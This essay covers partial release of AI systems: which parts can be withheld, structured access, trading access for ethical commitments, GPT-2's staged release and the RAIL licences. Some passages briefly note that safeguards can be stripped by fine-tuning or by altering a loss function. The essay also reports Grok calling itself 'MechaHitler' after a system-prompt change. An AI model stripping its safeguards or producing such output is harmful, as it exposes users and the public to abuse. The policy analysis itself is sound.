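# Withholding Key Parts of an AI System and Making Access Conditional on Ethical Commitments

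## Which parts of an AI system can be withheld, and what a developer hopes to get in return

Partial openness means releasing some components of an artificial intelligence (AI) system while withholding others or attaching conditions to them. It falls between full release, in which a developer publishes the whole system with no limits on its use, and full secrecy, in which the developer keeps both the system and the method behind it inside the organisation. A developer might publish a scientific paper but withhold the program that produced the results, or share a trained model only with applicants who promise not to use it for surveillance or weapons. Because others want what is withheld, the developer can ask for an ethical commitment in exchange for access.

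Withholding parts of an AI system became widely debated in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. It is easy to copy software and to make promises, so whether trading access for ethical commitments can work depends a good deal on which part the developer withholds.

### The components

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, describe the parts of an AI system in two phases. In the training phase, a program called the training code runs on specialised chips and processes a large body of data. This produces the weights, usually billions of numbers that store what the model has learned. In the inference phase, when someone uses the model, the input first passes through safety filters. A second program, the inference code, then applies the weights to the input to compute an output. Hardware and skilled staff are also part of the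 system, but a developer cannot publish them.

An outsider without the **training data** can run a released model and adapt it to new tasks, but cannot repeat the training or establish what the model learned from. Developers cite privacy, copyright or competition more often than size as reasons for withholding the data. The company Mistral let anyone download its model Mistral 7B but disclosed nothing about the data, citing competition in the field. Size need not prevent sharing. The Pile, an open text collection used to train several later models, takes up about 1,346 gigabytes, which *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) considers relatively accessible to host.

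Without the **training code**, outsiders can still run released weights and train them further with their own code, but they cannot verify the original results or produce a new version the same way. A published paper only partly fills the gap. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, observed that a neural network's results are hard to reproduce from the paper alone because they depend on finely tuned settings and on differences between machines. Published code is also largely unrunnable if it needs software libraries that only the developer has. Someone with working training code can also change it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives the example of editing the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training, so that it no longer penalises unsafe behaviour.

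Most of the dispute concerns the **weights**. An outsider who has them can run the model, study it, remove its safeguards and change its behaviour through further training (fine-tuning), without the developer's knowledge. The alternatives are to use the model on the developer's servers or to train a rival, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Even with the weights, not everyone can afford to run a large model. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 at early 2025 prices, not including the servers.

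The **inference code** is a poor thing to withhold, even though a model's weights can't be run without it. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT gave offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Shevlane points out that users then got no text at all unless they found a replacement for the missing code online, which gave them the full chatbot. Withholding the code did not separate harmless uses from harmful ones, and at most it kept out less persistent users.

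The **product code** surrounding the model includes the interface, the programs that connect the model to files and tools, and the system prompt, which is a set of instructions the developer adds to whatever the user types. Outsiders who can access the model another way can build their own product without this code, but they must redo the work and may not know why the original behaves as it does. Even a short piece of this code can change how the model behaves. Nobel and colleagues report that xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok to permit politically incorrect claims, and that within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts for their models, while OpenAI and Google keep theirs private.

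Withholding **safety filters**, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, gives a developer no bargaining power, because a person who receives the weights without the filters loses a protection but no ability. A developer would keep the filters secret to deny attackers a copy to practise on. Where the filters run matters more than who can read them, because users cannot switch off filters on the developer's servers but can run the model without them on their own machines.

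The more it would cost others to build their own equivalent of a component, the more bargaining power a developer gets from withholding it. The weights of a leading model therefore provide far more bargaining power than the inference code that runs them.

### From full secrecy to full release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) draws on releases from 2018 to 2022 to rank release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases make outside audits and research easier but risks harder to control. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven levels. They drop staged release, which is a timetable for moving between levels, and split the open end into more levels. The examples below come from Bengio and colleagues, except for GPT-J, which comes from Solaiman.

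| Level | What an outsider gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No direct use of the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Application only | Use through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Use from the outsider's own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | The same, plus further training on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | A copy of the weights to run and alter | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
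| Weights, data and code with use restrictions | The whole system, under a licence that forbids certain purposes | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The whole system, for any purpose | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

The biggest difference is between hosted access and open weights. With hosted access, which includes an app, an API and fine-tuning through an API, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can monitor what users do and cut them off. The developer can no longer do either once the weights are on someone else's machine.

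At several of these levels, a developer can also admit either everyone or only selected people. Vetted access limits hosted access to approved organisations. A gated download provides weights or code after the recipient applies or accepts terms. Solaiman counts gating as a barrier to the spread of files, but an unreliable one, because researchers share within their own circles and a developer cannot see a recipient passing weights to a colleague.

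A developer cannot attach ethical conditions to an AI system and still offer it as open source under the definition set by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard meaning of the term. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) reproduces the Initiative's definition for AI, which requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system. Users must be free to use it for any purpose without asking permission, so a licence that forbids even one purpose, such as surveillance, fails the definition.

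Shevlane thinks the usual debate, over which pieces of information to publish, is about the wrong question for a technology with both good and bad uses. Whichever files a developer publishes, people will either know too little to run the model at all or know enough to run it for any purpose. The developer also cannot take the information back, and recipients can pass it on.

An AI model is a tool as well as a body of information, so a developer can let people use it without giving them a copy. In this arrangement, called *structured access*, the developer controls how users interact with the system. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access needs use controls, which determine who may use the system and for what. It also needs controls on modification and reproduction, because a user who can retrain the model or build a copy can avoid the use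 controls. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was an early example. The company sorted uses into those it generally allowed, those it prohibited (such as spam) and those it judged case by case. It could also monitor traffic and block customers who broke the rules.

Engineers have tried to build similar protection into models that run on a user's own machine, for example by encrypting the weights or by making the model perform much worse if anyone alters them. Shevlane considers this work difficult and regards hosting as the natural way to provide structured access.

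### Publishing the goal and withholding the method

One proposal for partial openness is to publish only some of the source code. Krakovna suggested releasing the objective function, a formula that scores what the system does, while withholding the optimisation code, which adjusts the system during training to raise that score. Outsiders could then judge whether the system's goal adequately reflects society's values without learning how the system optimises for it. Krakovna was writing about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a human's, and considered it extremely unsafe to publish everything needed to run one. Bostrom reached a compatible view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that openness about goals is generally welcome because it favours projects whose goals many people can accept, but that openness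 about code may do harm in the long run.

The social network Twitter, now X, has since provided something close to a trial. In 2023 it became the first major platform to publish the formula that ranked posts in users' feeds, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A trained model predicted how likely a user was to like a post, repost it or reply to it. The formula multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added up the results. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a like counted for half as much as a repost, a reply for as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered for as much as 75. A 10% chance of a like therefore added 0.05 to a post's score, while a 1% chance of a reply added 0.27. Anyone could now see that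 the company was favouring posts likely to start conversations, or possibly arguments.

The formula still left much unexplained. Paying subscribers' scores were multiplied by two to four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that this does not mean two to four times the audience, because reach depends on a feedback loop between users and the ranking that the code does not describe. X published the code of a redesigned system in January 2026, but researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) found it of little use for understanding how the platform works.

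Chatbots pose an additional difficulty for the proposal. Developers commonly train them against a second model that has learned to predict human ratings, so much of the objective lies in that model's weights, and a short published formula would reveal little about it. Publication also does not prove that the running system uses the published goal, and Krakovna concedes that it is rather difficult to verify what a company is really sharing. The proposal usefully makes the developer easier to hold to account, but it requires nothing of outsiders and leaves open how a developer might hold them to account.

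### Four reasons for withholding

A developer may withhold a model's weights to **prevent misuse**, because it can publish them later but can't take them back once they are public. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again. Users can also remove safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer can't see them do it. If a model could help a few determined people do great damage, delaying its release sacrifices some benefit, while releasing it risks harm that nobody can reverse. This argument depends on the model adding to the risk from existing tools, which is called marginal risk, though many releases that each add a little can together add a lot.

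A developer might withhold its algorithms and code to slow a race. Bostrom imagines a developer close to building superintelligent AI that needs six more months to make the system controllable. With a comfortable lead, it can take those months. If every competitor has the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, and a developer that pauses loses the lead to someone less careful. A larger field is more likely to include such a competitor. For the same reason, developers can't adopt safety measures that make their systems slower. On this view, secrecy gives the leader more time, but this helps only if the leader spends it on safety. Bostrom also sees value in openness, because outside experts may be better than insiders at spotting dangers, and wide access makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits.

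**Gaining leverage.** A developer can offer access to the withheld part in exchange for a commitment. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) uses game theory to model a technology race in which the leader shares some discoveries with a laggard, who agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous technology. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. Sharing knowledge can work when offering money would not. A leader that promises money has reason to stop paying once the laggard has fallen too far behind to be a threat, and the laggard, foreseeing this, refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal. When the prize for winning is high, the deal is possible only if the gap between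 the two is neither too large nor too small.

A company that offers a model in exchange for ethical promises is attempting something similar on a smaller scale. It keeps its leverage if it supplies regular updates or hosted access, because it still has something to offer every month, but it loses that leverage as soon as it hands over the model as a file.

**Protecting revenue.** Ideas are easy to copy, and a firm that cannot exclude others from its discoveries may be unable to recover what it spent on them. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have argued that some monopoly profit, though it raises prices now, pays for later innovation. For a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, this argument is serious and not merely selfish, but it is incomplete because a firm can still benefit from work it shares. The benefits Bostrom lists include a head start while others catch up,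 sales of related services, and the ability to recruit researchers who want to publish.

Outsiders have trouble telling the commercial motive from the other three because withholding the same components can serve all four. The components most dangerous in the wrong hands tend to be those most valuable to a competitor. Solaiman notes that developers may withhold what others need for replication because of competition, intellectual property and the risk of misuse. Shevlane says that both commercial factors and fear of misuse lay behind OpenAI's decision on GPT-3. The developer also holds most of the evidence on how dangerous its system is, so outsiders cannot easily check whether its stated fear is proportionate. Openness is no more reliable as a sign of good motives. Foster describes it as a market strategy for some large firms, and reports that critics use the term "open washing" for claims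 of openness that improve a company's image more than they inform anyone.

Concern about misuse and interest in revenue lead to different decisions only in particular situations. A developer worried only about misuse would give a harmless component to a rival and turn away a rich customer with a harmful plan. A developer interested only in revenue would do the reverse. A restriction with mixed motives can still be useful, since keeping a model private for profit also keeps it from criminals. But mixed motives affect how long an ethical condition will last once a large customer objects to it.

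### What the bargain needs

For a withheld component to secure an ethical commitment, three things have to be true. The component must be hard to get elsewhere, the developer must be able to see breaches, and a breach must cost the user something. Two inequalities express this. A user accepts the terms if

*C* < *S*

where *C* is the cost of complying and *S* is the cost of the best substitute, meaning another system good enough for the same task, however the user obtains it. *S* includes delay and any loss of quality as well as money. Having accepted, the user keeps the terms if

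*G* < *p* × *L*

where *G* is the gain from a breach, *p* the chance that the developer detects it, and *L* the loss the user then suffers.

In an example with invented figures, the terms forbid a firm to sell a surveillance product that would earn it $1 million, and the developer has a 10% chance of finding out if it does. The firm's expected penalty is a tenth of what it would lose if caught, so it will keep its word only if that loss is more than $10 million. If the chance of detection were 50%, a loss of more than $2 million would be enough. Detection need not be certain, as Stafford and Trager also conclude for bargains between states, but the penalty must be larger when detection is less likely.

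In the same example, complying means forgoing $1 million, so an honest firm signs whenever a substitute would cost more than that. If the only penalty for a breach is loss of access, the firm can switch to the substitute, so it can lose little more than what the substitute costs. With a 10% chance of detection, the substitute would have to cost more than $10 million to keep the firm honest, ten times the amount needed to get it to sign. A signature is therefore weak evidence of future conduct, especially since a firm that intends to cheat will also sign.

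Cheap substitutes weaken both conditions, and substitutes for AI models get cheaper quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A developer that relies on scarcity therefore has to keep producing something new.

The developer's ability to enforce its terms depends largely on how it delivers the component. If it hosts the component, it can monitor use, which raises *p*, and it can penalise violations by ending access. If users download the component, the developer sees little of what they do and cannot withdraw it, so *L* consists only of court penalties and damage to the user's reputation. Licences with ethical clauses depend on these penalties. Both inequalities also assume that the user weighs the consequences and has something to lose. Some people would keep the terms out of conviction, even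 with no penalty. A criminal group working under a false name loses almost nothing when the developer closes its account, so the only effective condition against such users is one that the developer checks before granting access.

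## GPT-2: a language model released in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Given a few lines, GPT-2 could continue them coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abusive posts and spam in bulk. OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data.

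OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. Shevlane, who interviewed researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere for the thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, writes that staff also wanted to set an example. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that AI researchers had to change their publishing habits while caution still looked like a joke, or they would not be ready when caution mattered.

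### Four sizes in 264 days

GPT-2 came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text. In February OpenAI released only the smallest and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced that it would publish the larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each before deciding on the next. It released the weights of the largest version on 5 November, 264 days after the February announcement. By then other groups had published models of about the same size.

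| Date in 2019 | Weights that anyone could download | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | GPT-2, smallest version (OpenAI) | 124 million |
| May | GPT-2, second version (OpenAI) | 355 million |
| 20 August | GPT-2, third version (OpenAI) | 774 million |
| 22 August | OpenGPT-2 (two students at Brown University) | 1.5 billion |
| September | CTRL (Salesforce) | 1.6 billion |
| September | Grover, largest version (University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI) | Similar to the full GPT-2 |
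| 5 November | GPT-2, full version (OpenAI) | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI put almost no ethical conditions on the first version it published. It used a standard open-source licence and added a request that people use GPT-2 responsibly and label text they made with it. It did not define "responsibly". Shevlane doubts that the wording created a legal duty and knows of no attempt to enforce it. OpenAI had considered using licences against misuse, but a member of its policy team told Shevlane that such licences are not practically enforceable around the world, for example against authoritarian governments.

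### The terms for early access

OpenAI set real conditions only for the four research partners who could use the larger versions early. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text. OpenAI gave partners the weights, an interface for generating text, or both.

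*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's main review of the episode, summarises OpenAI's contract with its partners. A partner could use the model only for the research purposes listed in the contract. Without permission, it could not pass the model on, use it commercially or publish anything derived from it. The partner had to report on its work every four weeks and show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

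These terms were probably credible. OpenAI knew who held each copy, and leaking one would have badly hurt a university. But OpenAI had to negotiate each agreement separately, and every extra partner raised the risk of a leak or a hack. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models. OpenAI also chose who examined its model, and those researchers might fear losing access if they published unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access.

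The terms also led some researchers to build a substitute. A team at the University of Washington applied for access, and its lead researcher, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered a demo of the second- or third-largest version, without the weights or any way to change how the model chose among likely next words. The team wanted to study how a forger might evade detection, which the demo would not allow. Between April and late May, it built its own model, Grover, and trained it specifically to write fake news.

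### Re-creations during the wait

Zellers's team at first held back the largest Grover models, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought the models were dangerous. But the team published the training code, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-2, and sent the large models to researchers who asked by email. Zellers checked applicants by searching for their names on Google.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the project. Google donated the use of its chips for the final training run, which took about a week. Leahy later valued the donated computing at around $43,000.

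The copy was much worse than the original. Perplexity, a common measure of language models, expresses how uncertain a model's predictions are. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. In his *Addendum*, Leahy reported that his model had a perplexity of 43.8 on one standard test, compared with 18.7 for GPT-2, and 109.5 on another, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. He doubted that his model wrote even as well as OpenAI's smallest version. He had matched the original's size and hardware but had to guess at training details missing from the paper, which supports Krakovna's point that a paper alone is a poor guide to reproducing a model. Zellers thought that another month and more money would have fixed most of the problems.

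Leahy had planned to publish his model's weights on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's policy head, Jack Clark, described the risk of disinformation to him but did not quite convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make highly advanced AI safe, then argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that researchers needed to get used to caution before they built something worse. Leahy agreed and kept the model private, although OpenAI had given him nothing in return and could not have stopped him from publishing it.

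Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, succeeded where Leahy had failed. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and they adapted Grover's published code to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They released the weights on 22 August, two days after OpenAI published its third version. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, reports a training cost of about $50,000 and perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Shevlane places the model slightly below the full GPT-2 and above the 774-million-parameter version.

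The students actually used about $500,000 of computing, also donated by Google, because they trained ten models, although the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could have re-created GPT-2 for under $10,000, and that Google benefited from papers that advertised its chips. Re-creating the model was in principle expensive for an individual, but a company was willing to cover the expense for commercial reasons.

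Salesforce published CTRL in September. Users could specify the style of the text it generated, including that of a Reddit forum on conspiracy theories. The company asked them not to use the model to promote violence or hate, and conceded that the request had no legal force.

Several other groups waited for OpenAI to publish first. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had publicly released a full-size version. The chip maker Nvidia trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs also followed OpenAI's schedule. AI21 thought the danger was overstated but complied out of respect for its colleagues. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, and that the company expected the wait to be short. Firms could also forbid their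 researchers to publish, which universities rarely do.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that delayed a malicious user's access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. Most of the groups that could have ended the delay chose not to, but a single group ended it.

### What OpenAI found about misuse and detection

OpenAI monitored public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the participants showed little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the participants' interest to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning about misuse may have attracted some of the people it was worried about. In November OpenAI still reported no strong evidence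 of misuse. Monitoring public sites could reveal amateurs, but skilled criminals and state agencies do not plan their work there, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

The partners' experiments showed that misuse was possible. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and generated synthetic propaganda for each ideology. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to what people could already download.

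Generated text was harder to detect than the headline figures suggest. In May OpenAI published a simple detector and tested it on an even mix of human and generated text, where guessing would be right half the time. The detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and only 74% for the largest. Accuracy rose to between 93% and 97% when the model was limited to the 40 most likely candidates for each word, but a forger could turn that setting off. By November OpenAI had a stronger detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output.

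In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A detector that is 95% accurate on human writing will wrongly flag 50,000 of every million posts by real people, while one that is 99.99% accurate will flag 100. OpenAI concluded that websites also needed human judgement and information about accounts, such as how quickly they post. The Middlebury team found that Grover's detector missed most text from the fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred gave good reason to suspect an account.

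### The dispute over the delay

A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Many saw nothing special in the model and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Packt Hub collected tweets from critics, including the researcher Anima Anandkumar, who accused the lab of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work. Others resented that journalists had tried GPT-2 before scientists could. The online magazine The Gradient published both an appeal for release and a defence of withholding. The defence, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people would misuse their models.

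Later events mostly support the critics on the danger of GPT-2 itself. OpenAI found no wave of fake news, even after a near-equivalent became available in August. The company came close to agreeing with the critics in 2025, when its *How we think about safety and alignment* described the release as an example of "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power, and linked it to an old belief that AI would become transformative in one sudden leap. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later left the company, denied that this belief lay behind the decision and said many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its care. His larger worry was that the company now wanted overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back.

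The critics were also right that outside checking suffered. Four partners could not replace a research community, and in April one OpenAI employee alarmed a colleague by pointing out how little research the staff had on which to base the next decision. But outsiders could still study the smaller versions and, from May, a large collection of text generated by all four versions. Grover's makers studied both forgery and detection without GPT-2, which weakens the case that outsiders needed GPT-2 itself.

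The harm done by the delay is harder to judge, since nobody added up the research and products that people postponed. Developers built writing aids, games and a code-completion tool on GPT-2 during the delay. The Cornell scores suggest that the 774-million-parameter version was almost as convincing as the full one. If so, withholding the full version during the last stage, from August to November, did little to hinder honest users or forgers. OpenAI said in November that it had kept to its plan partly to give other developers a complete test case, although larger models had already appeared.

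The delay could help only if people used the time. OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw quiet until the manufacturer has repaired it. In *Why we release our security research*, the security company Elastic questioned part of the analogy. Attacks with generated text, images or sound exploit human perception, which no manufacturer can repair. OpenAI could use the nine months to warn the public and improve detectors, but there was no date when the problem would be fixed and release would become safe.

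The defenders' claim about precedent has better support. In early 2020 Google withheld a chatbot model with 2.6 billion parameters, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft withheld the weights of a 17-billion-parameter model. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that Microsoft did so because of concerns about generated text. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep models private, so the GPT-2 precedent may only have made an attractive choice easier to justify. It was also a precedent for withholding models rather than for trading access for written commitments, a practice that had reached just four research groups.

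Looking back on the decision in 2024, Clark drew a comparison with financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024). By then anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20, according to Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a different lesson in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that when a technology improves exponentially, a developer who waits for visible harm will act too late, so some precautions will look premature afterwards.

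It is impossible to know whether the delay prevented any harm, because there is no case of the same model being released all at once to compare it with. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, however it was released. The warnings and the delay may have helped, or skilled users may have misused the model without being detected. The closest comparison is the 75 days between the release of OpenGPT-2 and OpenAI's final release, when anyone could freely download a model almost as strong as the full GPT-2. OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse. But 75 days is a short time to build and run a disinformation campaign, and the public had already had six months' warning.

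## BLOOM and Stable Diffusion: ethical conditions written into the licence

OpenAI considered a licence against misuse for GPT-2 but doubted that anyone could enforce it worldwide. In 2022, BigScience, a research collaboration, nevertheless wrote a licence with ethical conditions for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, and the company Stability AI and its research partners put similar conditions on Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. According to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022), the release on 22 August included both the code and the weights, and the model ran on most recent consumer hardware. Users of the two models did not have to apply for a missing part, but the licences prohibited certain uses.

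Both models came with a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) traces this type of licence to a 2018 proposal. A RAIL resembles an ordinary software licence but lists prohibited uses of the model. An OpenRAIL is a RAIL that charges nothing and lets people change and share the model, as long as they pass the list on. "Open" refers to this free access and flexible reuse, according to the RAIL project's page *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*.

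### The forbidden uses

BigScience (2022) listed 13 forbidden uses at the end of BLOOM's licence. Nobody may use the model to break a law, exploit or harm minors, harass or defame people, impersonate them, or spread false or personal information that could hurt someone. Three clauses prohibit discriminating on legally protected grounds, harming people because of their behaviour or personality, and exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The licence also prohibits using the model for medical advice, for fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, and in policing, the courts, immigration and asylum, such as to predict who will commit a crime. Anyone who publishes text from BLOOM must disclose that a machine wrote it.

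The licence for Stable Diffusion, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), repeats 11 of these clauses and omits the ones on impersonation and on labelling machine-made content. Neither list covers weapons or military surveillance, which several later licences forbid.

Some of the clauses depend on the user's intent. Spreading a falsehood, for example, breaches the licence only if the user means to harm others. Other clauses ban a whole field of use regardless of intent, so a hospital that used a model to interpret scans would breach the ban on medical advice even if it had tested the model carefully. The labelling clause caused a similar problem. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that BigScience opened, a researcher objected that the clause affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Labelling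 such text as machine-written would defeat the purpose of disguising the message.

### From one user to the next

BigScience expected people to modify BLOOM and pass it on, so the licence defines "derivative" and "distribution" broadly. A derivative can be a fine-tuned version of BLOOM or a new model trained on BLOOM's outputs to perform similarly (distillation). Distribution includes offering the model as an online service. Anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative must give recipients a copy of the licence and include its use restrictions in any agreement with them, but may otherwise set their own terms. The requirement to pass on the restrictions comes from *copyleft*, a kind of open-source licence that requires later versions of a program to carry the same terms as the original.

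The licence gives BigScience few ways to respond to a breach. One clause reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically, but BigScience can use this right in practice only where it or a cooperative company hosts the model. The licence sets no penalty, and no clause ends a user's permission after a forbidden use. It calls the copyright permission "irrevocable". Because that permission is subject to the licence's conditions, BigScience could still argue that it never permitted the forbidden use, but it would have to do so in court.

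In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell examined this wording using an example in which someone harasses a victim with a company's modified version of a BigScience model. Adding one more user to his example shows where the obligation can fail. Suppose a firm fine-tunes BLOOM to sound more natural, a hobbyist builds the firm's version into a free app, and a customer uses the app to write hundreds of abusive messages to a stranger.

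The firm accepted BigScience's licence, so it must include the ban on harassment in its agreement with the hobbyist. Mitchell points out that the licence requires the firm to make the ban enforceable but does not require it to enforce the ban, or specify who else may. If the firm hears about the abuse and does nothing, it may not have breached anything. Under another clause, users must "require" their own users to comply. Mitchell could argue either way on whether this means calling out violators, threatening to sue them or suing them.

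The hobbyist is less likely to pass the conditions on. Developers often release an app under a short standard licence, such as the MIT licence, which sets no limits on what the app is used for. A hobbyist who does this and forgets to include the list of forbidden uses has breached the model's licence, but the customer never agreed to refrain from harassment.

If the hobbyist does include the ban and the customer accepts it, someone still has to sue to enforce it. The hobbyist has a contract with the customer but little money and perhaps little interest in suing. BigScience has the interest but no direct agreement with the customer. The victim has the strongest reason to sue but no agreement with anyone in the chain. Mitchell compares the victim's position with a lawsuit in which the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, argued that buying a television entitled it to enforce the open-source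 licence on the software inside. The RAIL text does not settle whether a victim could make a similar claim.

### The free-software objection

The free-software movement holds that users should be free to run a program for any purpose, and a RAIL deliberately restricts that freedom. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion therefore don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, even though anyone can download them.

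Supporters of the rule also have practical reasons for it. Each developer uses its own judgement to decide which purposes to forbid, and a steganographer or a hospital affected by that decision has nobody to appeal to. Restrictions also accumulate when someone combines components. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who builds a product from parts under several RAILs will probably have to follow the strictest set of rules. They add that a component under the GNU General Public License, the best-known copyleft licence, may prevent a developer from using an OpenRAIL.

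The licences' drafters concede that ethical conditions conflict with free software. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), they use the name RAIL to distinguish these licences from open source, and present ethical clauses as an option for developers, not a requirement. Their main argument is that without such licences, some developers may release nothing at all. Few research teams can afford a custom legal agreement, so without a ready-made licence, a team worried about misuse must choose between publishing with no limits and not publishing. For their 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences, and all four described this dilemma. One, an entrepreneur, said that licensing was outside the team's expertise and would have taken resources it did not have.

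The authors also argue that developers can tailor restrictions to a model's weaknesses in ways that general laws cannot. A translation model that often makes mistakes is fine for reading a menu but dangerous for translating a prescription. Its developer knows the error rate and can forbid its use on prescriptions, whereas a legislature is unlikely to write a rule for one model.

This is a good defence of a developer's decision to publish under a RAIL. Whether the licence changes how users behave is an empirical question, but researchers have mostly measured what is easy to count.

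### Adoption and compliance

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lets uploaders tag each model with a licence. McDuff and colleagues counted these tags in both their studies.

| Date | Models under a RAIL | Share of models with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | About 78,000 | 12.1% |

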